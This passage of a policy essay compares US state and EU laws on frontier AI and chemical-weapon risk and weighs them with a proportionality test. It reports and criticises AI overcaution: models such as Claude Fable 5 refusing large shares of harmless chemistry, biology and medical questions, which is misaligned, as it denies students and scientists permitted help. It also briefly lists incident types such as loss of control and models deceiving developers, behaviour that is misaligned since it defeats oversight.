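An early draft addressed this danger by defining a "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had one if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The first harm listed was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. Others included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. To avoid most of the duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability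 or came close to one. That would have been hard, because no test can certify a model as safe.

Lawmakers later replaced hazardous capabilities with "critical harms". According to Inside Global Tech, the version they passed defined these as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage that a model had caused or materially enabled, and the first category again included chemical weapons. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that the bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of enabling a critical harm. This was the bill's strictest duty, because a court could have decided that a model should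 not have been released.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate, but didn't deny that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

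The governor's point about specialised models is a good one for chemistry. MegaSyn, which ran on a 2015 Mac, is the kind of model he had in mind. But his two objections lead to different conclusions about how many developers a law should cover. It should cover more if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, but probably fewer if only high-risk uses matter.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on a new policy, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drafted a milder bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first.

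### The laws now on the books

The new law, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. MegaSyn does not meet that definition, however much computing power its owner uses, so the governor's complaint about specialised models also applies to the law he signed.

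Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each new model, giving its intended uses and any restrictions, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Most other duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

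SB 53 makes a voluntary safety plan enforceable by the state but leaves most of the plan's content to the company. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Once it has published them, it must comply with them, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law does not repeat SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

The penalties are small for large developers. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break the law without facing this fine. Few small companies can afford such a training run, but a start-up with rich investors and little revenue might.

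The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. It required developers to test a model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people through a chemical weapon (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

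New York's amended RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that both laws define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York gives developers less time to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office and help fund it. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

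SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026. From 2027, large developers must register with the state and pay a share of the cost of administering the law, as in New York. The requirements for a safety framework and a yearly audit by an independent third party take effect in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states discussed here that requires such an audit.

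The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with the law's section on frameworks and reports, and examines its internal controls. These checks don't establish whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. If a company's framework promised only a multiple-choice chemistry test and the company ran it, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied. The auditor may recommend improvements, but only to how the company ensures compliance.

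The European AI Act relies less on the company's own promises. Any developer that puts a model with "systemic risk" on the European market must evaluate the model and reduce the risks the evaluation finds, regardless of where the company is based or how much revenue it has. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the computation used to train it reaches a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level because of its capabilities, its number of users or other criteria. None of the other three laws could cover a general-purpose model below the computing threshold because of its capabilities.

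The EU's AI Act addresses chemical weapons in recital 110, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the possible systemic risks, including "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". Recitals help courts interpret the law but impose no duties, and the act's binding articles don't mention chemical weapons. The Commission published a more detailed code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign the code, but signing is the simplest way to show that they meet their duties under the act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk. One is that the model could help cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, which explicitly includes helping people design, acquire or use such weapons.

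| Law | Who must comply | Words on chemical weapons | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one, where the foreseeable harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
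| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report an incident, plus registration and a share of the cost of oversight | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
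| EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | None in the binding articles; recital 110 and the code of practice name chemical risks | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

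A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the European rules, roughly 200 times the largest American penalty for a single violation. The American maximum of $3 million would do little to deter such a company. The American laws probably depend more on embarrassment and on the risk that a published framework the company ignored will later be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

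### What counts as a chemical catastrophe

The three state laws share one definition of catastrophic risk. For New York, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes wording that matches the California and Illinois texts. In a chemical case, the definition has four parts:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. A model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical weapon.
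3. The developer's conduct in building, storing, using or releasing the model materially contributes to the harm.
4. More than 50 people die or are seriously injured in a single incident, or property damage exceeds $1 billion.

The laws' minimum number of victims excludes ordinary poisonings. None of the three laws defines "chemical weapon", but even if a court used the treaty's broad definition, developers would not have to plan for a case like Carol Anne Bond's. A repeat of Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Matsumoto, which killed seven people and injured 600, would qualify only if enough of the injuries were serious, and the laws don't define "serious" either.

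Expert-level help and material contribution to an attack are separate requirements, which matters particularly for chemistry. In the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, the model often provided expert-level chemistry instruction without detectably improving the science of the plans. A developer with that result could accept that its model gives expert-level help and still argue that it wouldn't materially contribute to an attack. A regulator might answer that the trial was too small to rule out a contribution. The laws set no minimum size for a material contribution, so a company can adopt a standard like the researchers', under which a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% would not count.

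The definition also limits what developers have to report. For chemical weapons, a "critical safety incident" means harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk. The other kinds of incident concern stolen models, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. If a company found that a user had spent weeks asking about toxic gases and crowded stations, and closed the account, neither SB 53 nor SB 315 would require it to tell anyone, since nobody had been hurt. Judging by press reports of what followed, they wouldn't require a report about the hundreds of ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons either.

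This seems to be a gap. The OPCW's specialists wanted national authorities to watch for signs of misuse before an attack, and the developer of a hosted model is well placed to see them. But a duty to report every alarming conversation would send officials thousands of innocent people's questions. A narrower duty could cover only users whom a trained reviewer has judged to be planning mass violence, or require only yearly totals. None of the three states has tried either approach.

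### Information available elsewhere

SB 53 includes the toolmaker's second premise in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risks from a model's answer if people can already find the same information "in a substantially similar form" in a publicly accessible source other than a foundation model. Illinois used the same words, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that New York's law also has the exclusion.

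This is a rule about marginal risk, and the baseline is the internet, books and other sources that aren't foundation models. A developer can't use the exclusion by pointing out that a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model would have given the same answer. So a series of companies can't each qualify by showing that its model adds only a little to the previous company's.

SB 53 is better on this point than the abandoned draft of SB 1047, whose test was whether a harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a "covered model". Only the very largest models were covered, so the baseline included every smaller model on the market. As those smaller models improved, a covered model would have added less by comparison, and its developer's duties might have shrunk even though the total danger had grown.

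The old draft was better in another respect. Its test was how much harder the harm would be to cause without the model, which is close to what researchers mean by uplift. The test in SB 53 is whether the information is available. But a model can help a great deal even with public information, for example by finding the right page among thousands, explaining it to a beginner and identifying the step he has misunderstood.

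Take the invented case of 20 attempts a decade, each killing 100 people if it succeeds. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, and that 0.8 of the extra percentage point comes from finding and explaining public information faster. That part of the model's effect costs:

20 × 0.008 × 100 = 16 expected deaths a decade

The developer may leave 16 of the 20 additional deaths out of its assessment if the exclusion covers explanations of public material, but must count most of them if the exclusion covers only near-copies of existing pages.

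The correct reading depends on the phrase "substantially similar form". An answer that combines facts from a dozen sources into one plan, fitted to the user's equipment, is arguably not public in a similar form, even if every fact in it is. This is the more natural reading, since the legislature could have written only "publicly accessible". The exclusion would nearly always cover a general description of how nerve agents affect the body, but almost never advice on what went wrong in a particular experiment, because nobody has published an answer about that experiment.

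Other words are uncertain too. A report in a university archive may be "publicly accessible" although hardly anyone could find it. SB 1047 as passed had a similar exclusion, but for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so it would not have covered such a report. It's also unclear whether a website where someone has posted a chatbot's answer counts as a source other than a foundation model. It shouldn't, because developers would then be excused for a model's mistakes once enough people had copied them.

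In practice the developer applies the exclusion first, when it assesses its own model. A government that doubted the result would have to repeat the comparison, and publishing the details might be dangerous. The laws let companies redact their reports for public safety if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An auditor in Illinois can see the unredacted version, but outsiders in California generally can't.

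The European code has no exclusion like the one in SB 53. It does let a signatory skip some outside evaluation by showing that a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. SB 53's exclusion rules out using other models as a baseline. The code's provision affects only how much testing a developer must repeat, and the earlier model must itself have had acceptable risks.

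### One danger among several

If legislators decided that AI adds nothing to chemical weapons and removed the word "chemical" from all three state laws, hardly any company's position would change. The same developers would still have to publish frameworks, because the laws also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crimes, and models that escape their developers' control. The only difference is that they would no longer have to include chemistry in their assessments.

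Chemical weapons are a small part of the laws' stated rationale. California's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as the catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but not chemical attacks. Chemical weapons appear only in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, alongside biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Europe's code lists four risks, and chemical weapons are one of four weapon types within one of them.

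No legislature has singled out AI developers solely because a model might produce a plan for a chemical weapon, which weakens a common form of the toolmaker's complaint. To show that the oversight as a whole is unjustified, the toolmaker would also have to rebut the arguments about pathogens and cyberattacks.

Lawmakers seem to have named chemical weapons because officials usually group them with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The findings in SB 53 cite no evidence about chemistry. The requirement isn't very burdensome, because a company that already tests for biological risk can add chemical tests for much less than a separate programme would cost. But none of the three laws requires separate chemical results, so a developer could probably comply by publishing a joint rating for biology and chemistry based almost entirely on biology.

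### The Illinois dispute over liability

Before Illinois passed SB 315, its General Assembly considered SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have limited developers' liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer would not have been liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report.

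The protection would have barred negligence claims over the worst attacks. Recklessness normally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, while negligence means falling short of reasonable care. A company that ran poor chemical tests because nobody had thought hard about them might well be negligent but not reckless, and it could still have followed its published protocol fully.

Under SB 3444's threshold of 100 victims, a careless developer could have owed less for a larger disaster. If damages were $10 million per death, to take a hypothetical figure, a developer that a court held liable for 99 deaths could owe $990 million, but with one more death it would owe nothing. There is an argument for capping a company's liability for enormous disasters, as some countries do for nuclear power, but a company would still pay up to the cap.

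Cutinello, reporting on a Senate hearing, described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the company told Wired it supported this approach because it reduces the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses have the technology. OpenAI also said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. A fuller defence might be that protection from ruinous lawsuits rewards companies for publishing a safety plan and sticking to it. Developers might also know in advance what the law expected of them, which would address Howard's main worry about words like "unreasonable".

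SB 3444 would have given most of the largest companies protection without requiring much new work. It treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's "substantially similar" framework, and California already required large developers to have one. A developer could also qualify by producing a similar protocol and then agreeing to be bound by the European code, which the leading American developers apart from Meta had largely signed, or by making an agreement with a federal agency to have its models evaluated. But the bill would have required a developer that runs its own model to describe how it monitors for critical harm, which the California framework doesn't spell out.

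Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that transparency laws should ensure accountability and not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill left developers liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms, so "all" was an exaggeration. Legal scholars also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, who wants AI safety to rely mainly on liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

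Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Miller (2026), in *It’s just a bill*, quoting Wired). The figure deserves some caution because the question, as Wisor described it, didn't include the conditions a company would have had to meet for the exemption.

Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It used California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for public information. It would have gone further than California by requiring large developers to write a plan that, if it worked, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, and by barring them from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. These requirements brought back the core of SB 1047,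 and the bill added new duties to protect children who use chatbots.

Both companies have commercial interests in what the law says, so this isn't simply a contest between a careless company and a careful one. A rule based on "unreasonable" risk, for example, may suit a company that has already spent heavily on safety. If a developer had released a model with weak chemical safeguards, SB 3261 would have let the state act before anyone was hurt, while SB 3444 might have left victims of a chemical attack unable to recover anything from the developer.

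Neither bill became law in the spring session. SB 3261 was still awaiting a Senate vote in mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) showed no further action by mid-July. SB 3444 will lapse unless legislators revive it before their term ends in January 2027.

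SB 315 passed instead, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate. It leaves out both the protection from liability that OpenAI wanted and the ban on unreasonable risk in the bill that Anthropic backed. It gives victims no new right to sue, but its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and SB 53 has the same sentence. A victim of a chemical attack in either state could therefore still sue a developer for negligence, though proving it would be difficult.

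### Washington and the states

As of autumn 2026, no federal statute required AI developers to test whether their models could help with chemical weapons or to publish a safety framework. It is, however, a federal crime for anyone, including AI developers, to knowingly help someone obtain a chemical weapon.

Attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI have so far failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that part. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. In the same order, he threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a proposal for a federal law that would override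 state AI laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it. The order didn't stop New York and Illinois from following California. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 the next spring even though Trump had recently floated another order on AI (Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Schweikert reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to build a "de facto" national standard by copying the laws of California and New York. Large companies would much rather write one framework for every state than a different one for each.

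All three states have prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may accept a federal incident-reporting system at least as strict as its own. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also includes independent audits.

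If Congress overrode the state laws without adding duties of its own, American developers that sell in Europe would still have to assess chemical risks under the AI Act, though the public might see less of the results. Developers that stay out of the European market would have no such duty under any of these laws.

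## Whether the burden on developers is proportionate

A duty on developers can make chemical attacks less likely and still be a bad rule, because it costs too much or because something gentler would have worked. European courts handle this problem with the proportionality test, which has four parts:

1. The government has a legitimate aim.
2. The measure helps to achieve that aim.
3. No milder measure would do as well.
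4. The burden is in balance with the benefit.

The European Court of Justice applied the test in *Fedesa* (1990), when makers of animal medicines challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. It upheld the ban and said judges should overturn such a policy only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The European Court of Human Rights reasons similarly about limits on free speech. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical standards forbids rules that restrict trade more than a legitimate objective requires, taking into account the risks of not meeting that objective. American courts have no such general test, but legislators anywhere can use the test's four parts as a checklist.

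### Aim and fit

Preventing mass poisoning is clearly a legitimate aim. The second part of the test is harder to meet because some levels of oversight prevent poisoning less directly than others.

A published safety plan prevents an attack only if writing it, or having to answer for it later, makes the developer more careful. A required test helps only if the developer changes the model or its safeguards in response to the results. An outside audit checks whether the developer kept its promises, so it does little good if those promises are weak.

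A licence is the most direct form of oversight because it lets officials stop a release. But they would have to tell dangerous models from safe ones, which developers themselves often can't do. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about its revised safety plan, that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Chemistry has had much less testing. Officials who had to approve or reject a model on such evidence would often be guessing.

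Some developers want governments to have this power anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that a government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, according to Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist who disagrees with him. The same month, Anthropic abruptly disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export control order of 12 June that cited national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Users got Fable 5 back at the start of July. The order was not a licensing decision and had no stated connection with chemistry, but it cut off every user for nearly three weeks, including those doing routine work such as spreadsheets.

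### Voluntary commitments as the milder measure

A voluntary promise by developers is the obvious milder alternative to a legal duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety plans before any law required one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that eleven companies have followed Anthropic in adopting such a plan. If these promises work as well as a law would, the law fails the third part of the test.

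In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, published in April, Sofi (2026) argues for a law that would make every AI developer submit its tests of what its models can do with weapons to an outside body with the knowledge to judge them. The essay begins with an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, who would design tests of what Claude can do in those fields and respond when worrying queries increase. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. Sofi compares these employees to the verification officers of an arms control treaty, except that they answer to a chief executive in a competitive market, who can overrule or dismiss them. The OPCW has the expertise to check their work but no power to see it.

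The essay somewhat understates what the law already requires, since signatories to the European code of practice must assess chemical risks. It is right about the lack of visibility, though, because joint ratings for biology and chemistry do not show how thorough the chemical tests were.

Sofi's main evidence that promises are fragile is a change Anthropic made in February 2026. In its first plan, from September 2023, the company set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required, and said it would pause training and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The third version dropped the pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on its own judgement of whether a release was worthwhile.

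Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, also writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the plan and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that it was easy to get a different impression.

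Anthropic gave several reasons for wanting more flexibility:

- The total risk depends on every developer, so a company that pauses alone may simply fall behind less careful rivals. The Anthropic policy calls this a collective action problem.
- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. The company often couldn't say whether a model had crossed one.
- Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models may be impossible for any single company, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments.

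Williams and Freund add that the old plan gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger an expensive pause. They disliked the change at first but came to mildly favour it, because they think an honest weaker promise is better than a strong one that nobody expects the company to keep. The new plan also requires a public report on risk every three to six months. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and an outsider has to review the report only in narrow circumstances.

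The change matters less for chemical weapons than the headlines suggested. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic still promises to keep at least its existing protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These protections include safety classifiers, limits on access and security against theft. The pledge it broke was about dangers further in the future. So Sofi's prediction that voluntary arrangements won't survive competition has not yet come true for chemical weapons, at least at Anthropic.

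The collective action problem is an awkward argument for a company to use against regulation. If a company can't afford a safeguard only because its rivals don't adopt it, a rule that binds all of them solves the problem, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should push harder for such rules. The ambiguous thresholds do count against regulation, because a legislature that wrote a precise threshold into law in 2023 would have made the mistake that Anthropic has since corrected. Both points are consistent with a law that requires developers to look for chemical risk and report what they find, without fixing in advance the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

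Voluntary safeguards are also uneven. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts, including 15 they thought any well-designed model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, and three refused about 1% of the time. The study comes from a company that builds AI for science, and it isn't about chemistry, but the spread is so wide that these caveats hardly matter. Promises by the most careful developers do little about the others, and an attacker can choose which model to use. A law could bind at least some of the less careful developers.

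Voluntary promises burden developers less than a law would, but they are less effective, mainly because the companies that make them are the ones that least need a law. This is a reason to set a legal minimum, but not to require more than careful companies already do.

### What safeguards cost chemists and students

Anthropic says it put its chemical and biological safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gives no figure, and the statement leaves out the burden on users whose harmless questions go unanswered.

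Researchers have measured that burden in several ways. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked models how to make 50 harmless chemicals, among many other targets. Weidener and colleagues asked for help with protein design targeting an ordinary human protein. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, used existing sets of medical questions and counted refusals separately from mistakes.

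| Study | Harmless requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | How to make a harmless chemical | 0–7% for nine of eleven models, 39% for Claude Fable 5, 96% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Weidener and colleagues | Protein design with a human target | 20% on average, and from 0% to 91.5% depending on the model |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | Questions in the style of American medical licensing exams | 17.4% for Claude Fable 5, at most 0.4% for three other models |
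| Okonkwo and colleagues | Diagnosis of rare diseases from symptoms | 99.4% for Claude Fable 5, 0% for three other models |

The chemistry figures in the first row are the most relevant, and they show that only some models refuse a large share of harmless chemistry requests. A low figure doesn't prove that a model's safeguards are good, since a model with no safeguards would refuse nothing. Fable 5 also refused up to 75 of 800 questions about basic properties of molecules, such as their weight. Wang and his colleagues have an interest in models that answer freely, because their company sells chemistry done in an automated laboratory, but it's understandable that a chemist would be annoyed when a program won't work out a molecular weight.

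Students seem to bear a large part of the burden. In the study by Okonkwo and colleagues, 92% of the exam questions that Fable 5 refused came from the basic science part of the exam, which supplied only 45% of the questions it answered. Users also posted screenshots in which the model flagged questions about mitochondria or how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who said he couldn't even say "hello" to the model and suspected his past conversations about biology were the reason. These anecdotes show that absurd refusals happen, but they don't measure how often.

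Anthropic's products are meant to limit the disruption from a flagged question by passing it to an older model. Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the paid developer API, found no sign of this in any of the 1,945 refusals they recorded. A refusal delays someone who can easily open a different chatbot by a minute or two, but someone who has built a laboratory's software around one model may lose the whole experiment.

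Anthropic released a retrained classifier on 7 August 2026, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that in the company's tests the new classifier cut the number of biology questions passed to an older model by about 85%. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version still caught harmful content. If so, most of the earlier refusals had not improved safety, and the first version failed the third part of the proportionality test. The company had told critics in June that it needed to be too cautious at first, and it's true that nobody can tune a classifier perfectly before people use it. Questions about toxicology and molecular design still go to an older model, so many working chemists will have noticed little improvement.

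Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of their harmless prompts, up from 33% for the previous version. Both versions refused all of the riskiest prompts, so the extra refusals added no protection in this test. Another developer's model, Grok 4.20, refused 3% of the harmless prompts and 82% of the riskiest ones. Whether it is acceptable not to refuse the other 18% depends on how much the answers would help an attacker, and even the riskiest prompts in this part of the study described legitimate research.

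These refusals are mostly the companies' own choices, because no law discussed here tells a developer which questions to refuse, so it would be unfair to blame all of them on regulation. But a law that punished developers for every harmful answer and never for unnecessary refusals would push them toward the 96% model. A legislature could reduce that pressure by making developers report both kinds of error.

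### Vetted access for researchers

Developers can reduce the burden on scientists by checking who they are and then relaxing the safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists access control as one of five kinds of safeguard that developers now use. The others are filtering the training data, further training to make the model refuse, monitoring, and testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have programmes that vet users for access to advanced abilities, according to the Financial Times's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Amodei said in June that pharmaceutical companies already have rules for handling dangerous material, so AI companies could "piggyback" on them.

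That is sensible for a chemist at a large drug company, but it would work less well for a retired chemist, a student at a small college or a researcher in a poor country, who may have nobody to vouch for them. None of the three companies appears to have published how many people apply, how long they wait or how many it turns away, so any estimate of this burden is a guess.

Vetting also can't always reveal a person's purpose. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes scientists who hid their location and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify a virus, which might have been legitimate research. Anthropic closed the accounts, though it could not say whether anyone meant harm. The concealment made that decision easier than most. An honest chemist who studies pesticide toxicity may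 look just as suspicious to a classifier, and can appeal only if the company chooses to allow it.

### Small developers, large firms and free speech

For three other costs, critics have offered arguments but hardly any measurements.

Nobody appears to have measured what compliance costs a small AI developer, but people worry because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a law required three specialists who together cost $750,000 a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.15% of it on them, while a start-up with $5 million would spend 15%. The American state laws avoid most of this problem by applying their main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Small developers there face a greater risk from a future law without such a limit, or from a large customer that insists on the same paperwork.

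The claim that regulation helps large firms rests on the same arithmetic. Howard, Dickinson and Senator Paul all made versions of it, and it is plausible, but none of the AI laws has been in force long enough to show an effect on competition. Exempting small firms also changes the argument, because only large firms then bear the cost. Voluntary safeguards can hurt competition too. Mint reports that some experts accused Anthropic of trying to hold back its rivals when it deliberately made Fable 5 less useful for building advanced AI.

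The First Amendment restrains the American government, not private companies, so a company that decides to refuse chemistry questions violates nobody's constitutional rights, but a law requiring the same refusals would face a serious challenge. Requiring companies to publish information can also raise First Amendment problems. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A report on whether a model passed a chemistry test is closer to ordinary product information, which courts usually give governments more room to require. The refusal rates come closest to measuring lost speech, but they don't count people who never asked a question because they expected a refusal or feared being watched.

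The anonymous biologist on Cremieux's site predicts much larger losses, saying harsh rules would delay new medicines for decades. That might happen if every model had to refuse as much as Fable 5 did on its release, but no rules in force are nearly that strict.

### A break-even calculation

The fourth part of the test requires comparing these burdens with lives. Governments do this with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2024.

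Take the earlier invented example, in which a model adds 20 expected deaths a decade, and suppose that a rule on developers would prevent 30% of that harm:

0.3 × 20 = 6 deaths averted a decade

6 × $13.7 million = $82 million a decade, or about $8.2 million a year

The rule is worth having if it costs less than $8.2 million a year in total, counting the developers' expenses, the government's and the users'. (The calculation leaves out injuries, panic and damage to property, which would raise the figure.)

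Even a small share of mistaken refusals could outweigh the $8 million benefit. If people send chatbots 100 million harmless chemistry questions a year like those Wang and colleagues used, and each refusal wastes five minutes, worth $2.50, refusing 3.3% of the questions would cancel the whole benefit. The wasted time would cost $17.5 million at a refusal rate of 7%, $97.5 million at 39% and $240 million at 96%. On these figures, the benefit could justify the safeguards of most of the models they tested, but the safeguards of the two strictest would cost far more than they save.

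Now suppose that each successful attack kills 10,000 people instead of 100, and keep everything else the same. The model adds 2,000 expected deaths a decade, and the rule averts 600:

600 × $13.7 million = $8.2 billion a decade, or about $820 million a year

The benefits of even the model that refused 96% of harmless questions would now outweigh its drawbacks. The two cases differ only in the number of deaths per attack, with the same chemistry, law and safeguards.

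The table applies the same method to each level of oversight and shows what share of the added deaths each duty must prevent to be worth its cost. The yearly costs are invented and cover only the chemical part of each duty, since developers would have to test for biological and cyber risks anyway.

| Level of oversight | Invented cost a year | Share it must prevent at 100 deaths per attack | Share it must prevent at 10,000 deaths per attack |
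|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | $1 million | 4% | 0.04% |
| Required tests | $5 million | 18% | 0.2% |
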